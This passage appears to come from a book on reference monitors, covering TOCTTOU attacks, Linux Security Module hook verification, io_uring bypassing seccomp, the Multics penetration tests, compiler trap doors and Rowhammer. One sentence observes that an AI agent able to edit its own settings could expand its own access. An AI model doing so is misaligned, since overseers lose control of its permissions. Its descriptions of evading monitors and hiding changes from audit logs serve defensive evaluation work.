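A monitor can check every request and still allow a forbidden access if the system then uses a different object from the one the monitor checked. Suppose a wrapper, which is code that intercepts system calls before the kernel acts on them, enforces the rule against reading up. Umar may read *menu* but not *plan*.

1. Umar's program stores the name "menu" in its own memory and asks the kernel to open the file whose name is stored there.
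2. The wrapper reads the name, finds that Umar may read *menu*, and lets the request continue.
3. Another thread of the program, which runs at the same time and shares its memory, changes the stored name to "plan".
4. The kernel reads the name and opens *plan*.

The policy was correct and the wrapper applied it to every request, but the check failed because of a time-of-check-to-time-of-use error. The wrapper and the kernel read the name separately, and Umar could change it between the two reads.

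*Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, a 2007 paper by Robert Watson of the University of Cambridge, showed how serious such errors were by demonstrating attacks on three wrappers of this kind, GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG. The attacks could give a program privileges it should not have had, or keep its actions out of the audit log. Research systems and commercial antivirus products both used these wrappers widely. The attacks depended on programs running concurrently with the wrapper, so testing it with one request at a time would not have revealed the problem.

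The gap can also fall between two system calls, when a program checks a file by name in one call and uses the name again in the next. In *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, Wei and Pu listed 224 pairs of file-system calls that might allow an attack through this gap. Using monitoring tools based on the list, they found new cases in widely used programs, including the text editors vi and emacs.

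The remedy is to look the object up once, then check and use that same object. A hook inside the kernel runs after the lookup, which makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a later function may look the object up again.

### Missing checks in Linux

The hooks were created to avoid choosing a single policy for Linux. Several groups maintained their own security patches for the kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linux Security Modules*, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, described a general framework he would accept after a presentation by the National Security Agency. The framework would supply the hooks, and each group could write a module with its own policy. In version 2.4.16 of the kernel, Linux Security Modules (LSM) had 216 hooks, which could call 153 functions in a module.

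Skilled kernel developers had placed these hooks by hand, and little had been done to verify that the hooks covered everything. The IBM group tried two methods. Zhang and colleagues used static analysis, which examines source code without running it. Their tool, CQUAL, lets a programmer add labels to variable types in a C program. They used two labels, "unchecked" and "checked". Every protected object starts as unchecked and becomes checked when it passes through a hook. Any function that operates on a protected object is declared to require a checked one. CQUAL then follows the labels through chains of function calls and reports an error wherever an unchecked object could reach a function that requires a checked one.

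The kernel had too many variables to label by hand, so the researchers modified a compiler to find them and wrote scripts to insert the labels. Because CQUAL kept the same label on a variable throughout a function, the scripts also created a new, checked variable after each hook and used it in place of the old one from there on. Once the source code was ready, the analysis took about ten minutes on an ordinary computer of the time.

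It reported 524 errors in four parts of version 2.4.9, 431 of them in the networking code. Most were false alarms. Many came from functions that only initialised an object or counted its users, which needs no permission. The researchers identified functions of this kind by hand, and excluding them left 126 reports.

One report led to a working attack. It concerned fcntl, a system call that a program can use to lock a file. The program identifies the file by a number that the kernel assigned when the program opened it. The kernel looked up the number, and the hook checked the file it found. The kernel then passed the number, rather than the file, to the locking function, which looked it up again. Between the two lookups, another thread could make the number refer to a different file, and the kernel would lock that file instead. Logging in depends on two programs that lock a file anyone can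 read, so the error was potentially serious.

Linux without the hooks was safe from this attack because its own check came after the second lookup. The LSM developers had put their check before that lookup, in a place that looked reasonable. Tests with ordinary programs would probably not have exposed the error, since those programs have no reason to switch files at that moment. The researchers submitted a patch, and later kernels included it.

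The method was meant to cover all paths, but it skipped global variables, which made up less than 2 percent of the protected objects. It could also miss an unchecked object if a function took it out of a larger structure and stored it in a checked variable. The researchers knew of this second gap but had not yet closed it. A clean report would therefore have been good evidence of complete mediation, but not proof.

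The other method was to analyze the kernel as it ran. Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002), in *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework*, built a kernel that logged system calls, calls to hooks and operations on the main kinds of protected data. They recorded only one system call in 20 so that the log wouldn't grow faster than the disk could store it. They assumed that the developers had placed most hooks correctly, so if a hook usually guarded an operation but sometimes didn't, the exceptions were likely to be mistakes. The same operation, reached with the same request, should need the same permissions whichever path the kernel takes to it.

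This turned up several missing checks:

- A process can replace the list of user groups it belongs to, and a hook guarded the system call for doing so. An older 16-bit version of the call, which the kernel kept for compatibility, had no hook. The standard library no longer offered the old call, so the researchers had to write their test in assembly language.
- Each open file has a field that determines which process receives signals about it. A hook guarded the usual way of setting the field, but a program could clear it without a check by giving up a lease on the file, or set it through the driver for one type of virtual network device.
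- A program could change which signal the kernel would send, again without the check.
- A hook checked permission each time a program read a file in the ordinary way. But a program can also map a file into its memory and read it there, and no hook applied to those reads.

The LSM developers patched all of these except the last. Each read is checked because rights can change after a program opens a file, such as when an administrator changes the policy or the program passes the open file to another program. A program that had mapped the file could keep reading it even after such a change. The developers decided that files needing a check on every read must not be mapped, and they documented the limitation. Anyone who claims complete mediation has to settle whether a permission, once granted, remains good until the program gives up the object.

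Neither method was sufficient alone. The log showed which permissions the kernel actually checked, which the researchers found hard to determine from source code, but it covered only the code that ran. One standard set of benchmarks exercised about 20 percent of the kernel. Jaeger and colleagues reported that the two methods together had led developers to add or revise five hooks. That number is small compared with 216, which supports the assumption that most hooks were in the right place. But careful manual placement had still left five hooks to fix, and any later change to the kernel could open a new gap, so the researchers wanted kernel developers to rerun the analysis for each version.

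Researchers still use both ideas. *SoK* (2026), a survey of work on kernel bugs, describes tools that infer the rules from the kernel's code and flag code that breaks them. Some look for "double fetches", where the kernel reads the same value twice from memory that a program can change, the pattern behind Umar's attack. Other tools look for privileged operations that lack a check. *Software Vulnerability Analysis Across Programming Language and Program Representation Landscapes* (2025) gives MPChecker and WeChecker as examples.

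False alarms also remain a problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* (2025) calls precise static analysis of Linux impractical because the kernel is so large and changes so often. Less precise tools report bugs that aren't there when they include paths the program can't take. Some tools instead ignore any path that contains a check, whatever the check does, and so miss real bugs. Tools that infer the rules from existing code miss a check that developers forgot everywhere, because the code is consistent. Using a written list of the permissions each operation needs avoids this problem, but someone has to write the list.

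### One memory access, several translation units

A processor's memory management unit (MMU) checks memory accesses in hardware. It translates the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory, using a page table that the kernel maintains, and blocks any access that the table doesn't allow.

*Secure Memory Management on Modern Hardware* (Achermann, Hossle and colleagues, 2020) explains how the kernel and the MMU can together enforce a policy about files. Suppose Sarah's program maps the file *menu* into its memory. The kernel checks her permission when the program opens the file. When the program asks for the mapping, the kernel checks that the open file allows it. When the program first touches the mapped memory, the kernel writes a page table entry with the matching permissions, and from then on the MMU enforces them without the kernel's help. Each permission in the page table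 therefore derives, through this chain of checks, from the permissions on the file.

This arrangement assumes that every memory access goes through the processor's MMU, but on modern machines many don't, because network cards, graphics processors and other accelerators can read and write memory directly. Their accesses may go through a separate unit, the IOMMU, which does for devices roughly what the MMU does for programs, and many devices contain their own translation hardware. An access may go through several of these units in turn, and each can change the address, so one unit may allow a harmless address that a later unit translates into a forbidden one. The monitor for memory then consists of all these units, and the kernel has to keep their settings consistent.

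Achermann and colleagues sorted the resulting security bugs into three classes. In the first, software changes a translation unit's settings without authorization or makes them too permissive, for example by letting a device reach more memory than it should. In the second, a device or program accesses the monitor itself, as when a device writes to the IOMMU's control registers. In the third, software uses an address that is valid in one part of the machine in another part, where it refers to something else.

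The builder needs a map of the hardware to apply the four-step procedure here. Achermann and colleagues used a "decoding net", a graph in which each node is an address space or a device. A node either accepts an address, as a memory chip does, or translates it and passes it on to another node. An object's true name is the node that accepts the address and the address at that node. Every translation unit that software can reconfigure belongs to the monitor. The settings of the fixed units must also agree with the policy, but the builder needs to verify them only once.

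The graph also shows which rights to separate. In one example, a process on a co-processor needs the right to grant access to its own buffer so that a device can deliver network packets straight into it. It does not need the right to change the IOMMU's mappings, which would let it direct the device at memory the process does not own, so that right belongs to the IOMMU's driver alone. The two rights are separate entries in an access matrix.

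The researchers built versions of this design for Linux and for Barrelfish, a research operating system, and measured no loss of speed. They compared their policy model with the detailed specification by inspection rather than by formal proof. Even so, their hardware model was more complete than those behind some verified kernels. They note that the proof of seL4, one of those kernels, assumed a single MMU and gave no guarantees about devices that access memory directly.

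### Java's thousand checks

Java, designed partly to run code downloaded from strangers, included a monitor called the Security Manager from its first release. It could give each piece of code in a program its own permissions. If a downloaded applet tried to open a file for writing, the library function that opens files first called the Security Manager to check whether the applet was allowed to.

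Every library function that could reach a protected resource needed such a check. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024), the proposal that ended the system, reports that more than 1,000 methods (Java's term for functions) had to check permissions and more than 1,200 had to raise their own privileges. For example, a program without permission to read files might ask for the local time, which requires the library to read its time zone database. The library then had to use its own, stronger permission on the program's behalf. Each method that raised its privileges was in the same position as Hardy's compiler, and so was a possible confused deputy.

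The core library developers had to review every change to these methods, and to design and audit every new interface with the permission system in mind. They had also accumulated about 4,000 tests for it. Very few people benefited from this work. The Security Manager was off by default because its permissions were so complicated, and in the maintainers' experience most of the few applications that turned it on granted every permission to all their code.

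The maintainers marked the Security Manager for removal in 2021 and permanently disabled it in version 24 of the Java Development Kit, released in 2025. Mullan and Buckley expect to delete more than 50,000 lines of code, including tests. Besides the burden of the checks, they point out that hardly anyone used the system and that most current attacks on Java programs use malicious data, which the Security Manager was poorly suited to stop, rather than malicious code. Its removal therefore doesn't prove that a monitor in a language runtime must fail, but it does show how much work one takes to maintain when each new library function may need a check. Mullan and Buckley advise people who want to confine a Java program to do it from outside, with containers, virtual machines or the operating system's own controls, as they would for any other program.

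### Requests that avoid the system-call boundary

Moving the check outward works only while requests still cross the boundary where it sits. Seccomp, a popular control of this kind on Linux, filters a program's system calls, and many security products watch those calls for suspicious behaviour. Both rely on the kernel acting for a program only when the program makes a call that identifies the requested operation.

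The io_uring interface changed this to make input and output faster. The program writes requests to one queue in shared memory, and the kernel writes results to another. Chowdhury (2026) explains in *uringscope* that a busy program may submit millions of requests with a handful of system calls. In one mode, a kernel thread watches the request queue, and the program makes no system calls after setup. The standard tool for tracing system calls, strace, shows the queues being created but none of the requests in them.

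In April 2025 the security company ARMO published a working rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's activity, that used io_uring to evade products that watch system calls. The rootkit could open network connections or tamper with files without triggering the usual alerts. Schneier (2025), in *New Linux Rootkit*, pointed out that ARMO sells a product that it says blocks such attacks. ARMO therefore had a reason to make the danger sound large, but the weakness follows from how io_uring works, and the code was public.

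Hooks inside the kernel worked much better with io_uring because they guard the operation itself, which both io_uring and ordinary system calls have to reach. Metzmacher, a developer writing on the kernel mailing list in 2021, had checked four of io_uring's network operations and found that they went through the same security hooks as the corresponding system calls. Opening a file by either route also used the same internal function, including its hook. Some gaps remained, and Linux 5.16 added proper audit records for io_uring and hooks for some unusual features, such as making a request with different credentials, according to Phoronix's *SELinux/LSM/Smack Controls + Auditing For IO_uring Comes With Linux 5.16*.

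People who relied on seccomp could stay safe only by forbidding io_uring altogether. Docker, a widely used container system, blocks it by default, and Chowdhury reports that Google disabled it across its machines. Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, acknowledged that this had held the interface back. Axboe (2026), in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support*, proposed filters that examine the individual requests in the queue, and the kernel's developers accepted them for Linux 7.0.

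An administrator can attach such a filter to a process, whose child processes inherit it and cannot loosen it. But according to the manual page *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)*, the filter applies only to queues that the process creates afterwards. A program that already has a queue can go on using it unfiltered, so the filter has to be in place before any untrusted code runs.

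## Protecting the monitor from tampering

Anderson's first requirement, that the monitor be tamperproof, applies to its data and configuration as well as its code. If an attacker alters the access matrix, or the record of which user a program is running for, the monitor will enforce the false entry. An attacker might also change the configuration, for example by switching off a check. The attacker can also alter the monitor before it runs, while it is being built, shipped or loaded.

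*Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) is an early and unusually detailed account of such attacks. It describes tests made for the Air Force between March 1972 and June 1973 on Multics, the system on which Anderson's panel had hoped to base a secure system. Karger and Schell recalled in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that Honeywell had declined to work on Multics's security because it thought the system was already secure enough, and they wanted evidence that it wasn't. Working part-time, they looked for one weakness each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They debugged their attacks on an Air Force machine in Rome, New York, then used them on the one at MIT. They wanted to show that Multics was insecure, but their evidence came from attacks on working machines. They withheld the report until all the holes it described had been closed.

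### Privileged modes and rings

A processor with two modes reserves certain instructions for the privileged mode. On the Honeywell 645, the machine Karger and Schell attacked, one of these instructions loaded the register that pointed to a program's table of descriptors, which recorded what the program could access. If a user's program had been able to run this instruction, it could have supplied its own table.

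With only two modes, a designer tends to give the whole operating system full privilege, as in GCOS III. Rings divide privilege more finely. Multics had eight rings, numbered from 0 (the most privileged) to 7. The core of the supervisor ran in ring 0 and ordinary users' programs ran in ring 4. A program could enter a more privileged ring only through a gate, a piece of code with fixed entry points.

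The caller still chooses the arguments it passes through the gate. A user could ask a ring 0 routine to store its result at an address that ring 0 could write to but the user could not, so Multics first checked the address against the caller's rights. Karger and Schell bypassed this check with an indirect address that moved to the next entry in a list each time it was used. The check followed it to a permitted location, and the routine then followed it to a forbidden one. This was a time-of-check-to-time-of-use error like those Watson later exploited in system-call wrappers.

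Another hole came from an exception the designers had made for speed. The signaller, which told programs about faults such as division by zero, needed privileged mode. Switching rings for each fault was slow, so the designers let the signaller run in the user's ring. They thought this safe because a program could enter it only at its first instruction, where a test rejected invalid calls. But after rejecting a call, the code jumped to a crash routine through a register that the caller could set. An attacker could set the register, make an invalid call, and jump anywhere with the processor still in privileged mode. Karger and Schell said this flaw took half an hour to find.

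An evaluator should ask for a list of all the code that runs with privilege, then examine how each gate handles bad arguments. Failures in this handling may look like ordinary faults. For example, when an early attempt to exploit the signaller crashed the system, the maintenance staff blamed a disk error.

### Separate address spaces

A program's address space is the memory it can refer to. The 645's hardware checked every reference against the descriptor table, so users' programs could not tamper with the monitor as long as none of them had a descriptor that let it write to the monitor's code, its data or the table itself. Anderson had criticised the Burroughs 6700 for leaving some descriptors where users' programs could access them.

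To test the hardware, Karger and Schell wrote a program called the subverter, which tried one forbidden or unusual operation a minute for 1,100 hours, spread over a year. It found no random failures, but it revealed that one sequence of instructions, if laid out in memory in exactly the right way, could read or write a segment without a permission check. Honeywell told them informally that the error came from a modification to MIT's machine, which the company had then made to every other 645.

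Once the attackers could write to ring 0's memory, they did not need to change the monitor's code. Multics kept a supposedly unforgeable record there of the user each process was running for. The attackers replaced the name in this record with an administrator's and gained the administrator's rights, including access to the password file. The list of logged-in users still showed the real user's name, so it did not reveal the change.

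An evaluator judges this kind of protection by working out who can write to each region that holds the monitor's code, the access matrix or users' identities, and then who can change the tables that control that write access. A test program like the subverter is a useful supplement, but it has the same limits as a break-in test. If the protection fails, a write that should have caused a fault succeeds.

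### Devices that write to memory directly

Network cards and other devices can bypass address spaces unless an IOMMU checks their direct memory access (DMA). The evaluator has to confirm that, from the moment the machine starts, the IOMMU is on and no device can reach the monitor's memory or the IOMMU's settings.

CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) reports that the firmware on certain motherboards showed DMA protection as active during startup but had not initialised the IOMMU correctly. Someone who plugged in a malicious card could read or change memory before the operating system's defences loaded. Since the firmware's status display was wrong, an evaluator should read the IOMMU's settings directly, or try a forbidden transfer and see whether it fails.

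### Verified and measured boot

The protections described so far apply once the machine is running. Verified boot guards against changes to the stored copy of the monitor. The machine first runs a small piece of code that ordinary software cannot rewrite. This code checks the digital signature on the next piece before running it, that piece checks the one after, and so on up to the kernel. If a signature is wrong, the machine stops booting.

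Measured boot lets the machine start but records what it loaded. Each stage computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the next component and sends it to a security chip. The chip then updates a register:

> new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the component)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. Software can add to the register in this way but can't set it to a value of its choice, so altering a component changes the final result. Another computer can request a signed copy of that result from the chip and reject the machine if the result differs from the expected one. If nobody makes this comparison, the tampering goes unnoticed.

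Both methods examine a component when it loads, so neither detects a later change in memory. A valid signature shows only who approved the code, but the code may still have flaws. An evaluator should find out who holds the signing keys, whether the checks cover configuration as well as code, and whether the machine will accept an old signed version with known vulnerabilities.

### Who may change the policy

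Some program must be able to update the access matrix. In their working notes, Schell and colleagues treated this program separately from the one that decides on accesses, because the two may need different implementations. Hardware can make part of the access decision, but software does nearly all the updating.

Multics stored each file's access list in the directory above it, and anyone with permission to modify that directory could edit the list. Karger and Schell give the example of a user called Jones, who has no access to the file BETA but may modify its directory. Jones can therefore give himself access to BETA. An AI agent that can edit its own settings can expand its own access in a similar way. An evaluator has to check who can modify each parent directory, all the way up, and treat all of those users as if they already had access to the file.

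Unauthorised changes should show up in the audit records, but an attacker may be able to alter those too. Multics recorded when each file had last changed, and staff checked the dates on system files for signs of tampering. A routine for restoring backups could reset these dates. It was meant only for maintenance staff, but every user could call it through a gate, and Karger and Schell used it to hide their changes. Audit records are safer if they are sent to a separate machine, where an attacker who has taken over the first one can't rewrite them.

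### Trap doors planted before delivery

Multics reloaded ring 0 from a system tape every time it started, at least once a day. This erased a trap door that Karger and Schell had put in its memory, so they had to reinstall it before each session. To make a change permanent, they targeted the stored files the staff used to make the tape.

They used a forged identity to alter the binary code of a ring 0 routine and reset the file's date. The routine worked normally unless the caller supplied a particular 72-bit key, in which case it would copy any word that ring 0 could read to any place that ring 0 could write. They estimated that the whole job took 18 hours and $80 of computer time.

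Honeywell recompiled this routine in 1973, after Karger and Schell had briefed the company, so the trap door never reached other sites. To find out whether a trap door could spread that way, Karger and Schell made a harmless change, one instruction short of a working trap door, to the development copy for the newer 6180 machine. Honeywell shipped the change to its customers, including the Pentagon. The 1974 report hinted at the change, but nobody found it for about another year. A security audit at General Motors then uncovered it because the altered routine returned an odd error.

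Karger and Schell concluded that Multics, with some improvements, could serve users who all had at least a Secret clearance, but they thought an open system would require rebuilding it around a security kernel. Their search was too small to show how many flaws Multics had. Still, they found at least one in every area they tried and more in a quick look at the 6180, even though they considered Multics much better designed than its competitors.

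"Thirty Years Later: Lessons from the Multics Security Evaluation" (Karger and Schell, 2002) says that the trap doors mattered considerably more than any individual flaw. It also judges the mainstream systems of its time to be less secure than Multics, and notes that organisations still relied on penetration testing, which doesn't protect against malicious code that stays inactive until it receives a secret key.

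### A trap door in the compiler

Recompiling a routine from clean source code removes a trap door that exists only in the binary. The 1974 report warned that an attacker could get around this by altering the compiler. The Multics compiler for PL/I, the language of most of the supervisor, was itself written in PL/I. A corrupted compiler could insert a trap door whenever it compiled part of ring 0, and could reinsert its own corruption whenever someone recompiled the compiler.

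Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how he had done this to the C compiler for Unix, an operating system he had helped to create:

1. He added code to the compiler's source that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a second password, known to him, for any user.
2. He added more code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the result.
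3. He compiled this source with the ordinary compiler and installed the binary.
4. He removed both additions from the source.

From then on, anyone who compiled the compiler's clean source got a corrupted compiler, which in turn produced a corrupted login program. Neither program's source contained any trace of the corruption. Thompson said he got the idea from an "Unknown Air Force Document", which Karger and Schell later identified as their report.

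Reading a monitor's source code, or even proving it correct, doesn't establish what the machine will run, because a corrupt compiler can alter the program. To reduce this risk, the Orange Book's highest class, A1, required developers to generate new versions from source with a compiler kept under strict control. This makes tampering harder but doesn't detect a compiler that was already corrupt.

David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) describes a way to detect a compiler that has been tampered with, based on a suggestion by Henry Spencer. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler *A* was supposedly built by compiling its source *s* with an earlier copy of itself. The tester also needs an unrelated compiler, *T*.

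1. Compile *s* with *T* to get a new compiler, *B*. Its bytes will differ from those of *A*, because *T* generates different machine code, but it should behave as *s* specifies.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*, to get *C*.
3. Compare *C* with *A*.

If *A* has not been tampered with, *B* behaves in the same way as the compiler that produced *A*. Provided the compiler is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, both must produce the same output from the same source, so *C* and *A* will match bit for bit. *T* can contain trap doors of its own, as long as they don't affect this test. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways without knowing which second compiler the tester will choose.

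Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one he had deliberately corrupted. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so people still have to check the source for malicious code. Wheeler's web page on the method also describes a test of GNU Mes, a small compiler, that gave identical results on three versions of Linux. He regards this as limited evidence because all three used GCC and shared many other components.

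Reproducible builds extend the comparison to other software. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, tools and instructions gets an identical binary. Independent parties can then rebuild a package and compare the result with the distributor's binary, which would expose a change like the one Karger and Schell made to the stored binary. The most common obstacles are dates and directory names that the build process copies into its output.

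Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, reported that rebuilders had reproduced 97.2 percent of the packages specific to ordinary PC processors in the next release of Debian, a major version of Linux. That release now generally excludes new packages that aren't reproducible and updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. In June, Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work, described how to set up a Debian machine to install only reproducible packages. But if all the rebuilders use the same corrupted compiler, they will all reproduce its trap door, so the compiler still needs a test like Wheeler's. Another approach is to verify the binary itself, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

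### Hardware faults that break isolation

Anderson's panel assumed that the hardware worked, but Rowhammer attacks violate that assumption. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in closely packed rows, and activating one row rapidly and repeatedly can flip bits in the rows next to it. An attacker's program can do this using only memory it is allowed to access. If a flipped bit is in a page table, the program may gain access to the kernel's memory, even though the monitor correctly approved every access.

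Manufacturers have added defences, and researchers have repeatedly got past them. In 2025, an attack called *Phoenix* flipped bits on all 15 DDR5 memory devices tested. It gave full control of a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. SecurityWeek reported that all the devices came from one manufacturer, SK Hynix, and that refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack but slowed the system by 8.4 percent.

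A newer standard has the chip count how often each row is activated, so that it can refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* noted that current DDR5 systems did not support this counting and relied on defences that only make a successful attack less likely. Counting may not fully solve the problem, since researchers have reported bit flips on systems that have it. It can also leak information, because the extra refreshes cause delays that another program can measure. *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) proposes issuing these refreshes on a fixed schedule instead, which reduces performance by 3.4 percent.

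Transient execution attacks, such as Spectre, threaten secrecy. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them before the prediction is confirmed. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. By timing its own memory accesses, an attacker's program can work out from these traces what the discarded instructions read, which may include passwords or keys in the kernel's memory. Defences exist for known variants, but new variants keep appearing. In 2025, academics used one called VMScape to break the isolation between customers of cloud services.

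Either kind of attack may leave no trace in the monitor's logs. Inspecting the monitor's software won't reveal the weakness, so an evaluator has to record the exact processor, memory modules, firmware versions and refresh settings, and check them against the attacks known at the time. A new attack can invalidate the evaluation even if the system hasn't changed.

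## Keeping the monitor small enough to check

Anderson's third requirement is that the monitor be small enough to analyse and test completely, so that people can confirm it meets the other two. A program that is twice as long can take far more than twice as long to check.

### Counting paths and flaws

A path is one route that a run can take through a program. A single yes-or-no decision gives two paths, and each further independent decision doubles the number, so *n* decisions give up to 2ⁿ paths. Suppose a tester can run a million paths a second:

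| Independent decisions | Paths | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about a millisecond |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 18 minutes |
| 50 | about 1.1 million billion | 36 years |
| 60 | about 1.2 billion billion | 36,500 years |

In practice the outcome of one decision often determines another, which lowers the number of possible paths. Loops raise it, and so do concurrent programs, whose steps can interleave in many orders. Even running every path once isn't enough, because a path may work for most data and fail for a few values. The trap door that Karger and Schell planted in Multics needed only one extra decision, a comparison with a 72-bit key, but each random key a tester tried had one chance in 2⁷² of triggering it.

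Good structure can reduce the number of paths to test as much as small size can. If a program's 30 decisions are split evenly among three modules that can be checked separately, a tester has 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 paths to run instead of about a billion. This works only if the modules affect one another solely through defined interfaces, and someone has to confirm that too.

Another reason to keep the monitor small is that less code usually contains fewer flaws. If programmers left one security flaw in every 1,000 lines, a supervisor of 250,000 lines, about as large as GCOS III, would contain 250 flaws, and a kernel of 10,000 lines would contain 10. This rate is only illustrative, since real rates vary widely with the language, the programmers and the kind of code. An attacker needs only one flaw, so the kernel would be hardly more secure than the supervisor if nobody had looked for its 10 flaws.

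Reviewers are much more likely to find every flaw in the smaller program. If they have a 95 percent chance of finding each flaw, independently of the others, they have a 60 percent chance of finding all 10 in the smaller program and about a 3 in a million chance of finding all 250 in the larger one.

### Deciding what must be trusted

To shrink a monitor, a designer decides which code must be trusted, moves everything else out, and counts what remains. *Final Report of the Multics Kernel Design Project* (Schroeder, Clark and colleagues, 1977) describes an attempt to do this at MIT. When the project began in 1974, the Multics programs that could compromise security came to about 54,000 lines of source code. Perhaps a hundred or more programmers had worked on them.

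A useful test of whether code belongs in the monitor is whether it could break the policy with the access it has if it were hostile. The MIT group counted every program that implemented or affected any access control, including the access lists that users set for their own files. A kernel that enforces only security levels can be smaller, but those access lists then depend on code outside it.

The designer also has to include whatever the trusted code relies on. In the MIT group's definition, one module depends on another if the first can be shown to work only by assuming that the second does. Some of these dependencies are easy to miss. A module may keep its tables, or even its own program, in memory that another module manages. It also needs an address space to run in and a share of the processor's time.

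In Multics such dependencies formed loops. When a program needed a page of memory that was still on disk, page control fetched it and called process control to run another program in the meantime. Process control kept the states of idle programs in segments (blocks of memory) supplied by segment control, and loading those segments required page control. Nobody could show that any of the three worked without assuming that the others did.

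The group broke this loop by splitting process control into two layers. The lower layer ran a fixed number of virtual processors and always kept their states in main memory, so it didn't need page control. The upper layer shared these processors among any number of users' programs and could safely rely on page control. Similar changes elsewhere gave the group a design without loops, which a reviewer could check one module at a time from the bottom up.

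### Moving everything else out

Code can be moved out of the kernel if users could safely do everything it does themselves. For example, the Multics dynamic linker connected running programs to library routines. Removing it took out 2,000 lines, only about 4 percent of the total, but also 11 percent of the entry points through which users' programs could call the supervisor. A user could have tried passing bad arguments to any of those entry points.

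Sometimes a system's rules make it harder to move work out of the kernel. Multics allowed people to use a file even if they had no access to the directories above it. This made it harder to have ordinary programs follow a file's full name through a series of directories, with the kernel searching one directory at a time. The kernel had to search directories that the user had no access to, without revealing which names existed there.

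The group made the system return an identifier for every name that a user looked up in a forbidden directory, whether or not the name was real. If the user had no right to the file at the end of the path, the system refused access in the same way for a real file and an imaginary one. The group admitted that the interface was bizarre, but the change removed 1,000 lines from the kernel, and the same job needed only a quarter as much code outside it.

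A designer can also simplify the system's specification. Multics charged users only for the pages of a file that contained something other than zeros. Reading an all-zero page made the system allocate space for it and update the accounts, so a read could cause a write, perhaps across a security boundary. A simpler charging rule would remove both the extra code and the covert channel created by such writes.

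Schroeder and colleagues added up the savings as follows:

| Change | Lines saved |
|---|---|
| Move out the dynamic linker | 2,000 |
| Move out name management | 1,000 |
| Move out most of the login and accounting service | 9,000 |
| Move out most of the network code | 6,000 |
| Do part of system start-up in an ordinary process | 2,000 |
| Rewrite assembly language in PL/I | 8,000 |
| **Total** | **28,000** |

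This would have left a kernel of a projected 26,000 lines, about half the original size. The group had built trial versions of the first three changes, but the savings from network code and start-up were estimates. The Air Force suspended work on the wider project in October 1976.

Rewriting in PL/I saved 8,000 lines, but only in the source. It roughly halved the number of source lines and more than doubled the number of machine instructions, so it helps a person who reads the source but not one who has to check the binary.

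The group had hoped for a larger reduction. Its new memory manager, for example, still needed most of the old operations. The redesign mainly removed paths between pieces of code, so each operation ran in fewer and better understood circumstances. A line count does not measure this improvement, which may matter more than the lines saved.

### Counting what remains

The final count should cover everything that could defeat the policy, whether or not it is in the kernel:

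| Component | When it counts |
|---|---|
| Libraries | When trusted code calls them or they run with its privileges |
| Device drivers | When a driver can make its device reach protected memory, or handles secrets belonging to several users |
| Services such as login and backup | When they can override the policy or change the data it uses |
| Compiler and build tools | Whenever people have checked only the source code |
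| Processor, firmware and memory | Always, since the software's protection depends on them |

Hardware can determine how much of this software the kernel has to contain. Walker explained in *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* that devices on the PDP-11, a popular 1970s minicomputer, had direct access to memory, so their drivers had to be trusted and sit inside the kernel. Honeywell's Level 6 machine had an optional protection module that checked devices' memory accesses like any others, so its drivers could stay outside. On a modern machine, an IOMMU can also allow drivers to stay outside the kernel, if the monitor controls the IOMMU's settings.

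Walker rated the system's specification and its high-level code as the greatest risks, the compiler as a moderate risk, and most hardware as a low risk. Rowhammer and Spectre have since weakened the case for rating hardware so low.

Mahoney (1978), in *Revision of DoD ADP Security Directives*, wanted evidence for every step from the security model down to the machine's instructions, and for the microcode that carries out those instructions on some processors. Without a certified compiler, people could translate the compiler's output back into readable assembly language and compare it with the source by hand, but they would have to trust the translating program instead of the compiler. Comparing by hand is realistic only for a small kernel.

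### Three kernels for the PDP-11

MITRE started building a prototype security kernel for the PDP-11/45 in January 1973 to find out whether the idea worked. Mahoney describes the result as "a small structured computer program" that followed the mathematical model directly. The kernel provided separate processes that could communicate only as the model allowed. Programs running above it did everything else.

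MITRE then built a file system on this kernel for users with different clearances. In one demonstration, an officer downgraded selected air surveillance data so that users with lower clearances could see it. The project showed that a kernel could support a useful application, but not yet that it could support a complete operating system.

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), began building its own kernel in 1974 and later used it for a secure version of Unix. The kernel created processes, managed memory, and handled input, output and messages. It checked each access against recorded permissions, but a "policy manager" outside the kernel decided what those permissions should be. This simplified the kernel but did not reduce what had to be trusted, because a faulty policy manager could grant anyone access to anything. The kernel did not control covert channels.

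The Kernelized Secure Operating System (KSOS) was supposed to turn these prototypes into a product. Ford Aerospace began building it for the PDP-11/70 in 1978, with an "emulator" above the kernel to run existing Unix programs. Switching between processes was slow on the PDP-11/70, so the designers kept in the kernel some functions that earlier projects had given to separate processes. This made the kernel larger than its predecessors'.

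John Nagle, who wrote the KSOS file system, recalled in the Unix forum post *Unix (In)Security* (jbn, 1985) that the kernel would not fit into the 64 kilobytes available until the programmers removed all the speed optimisations. They rejected schemes for using the memory hardware to hold a bigger kernel because those might have introduced security bugs.

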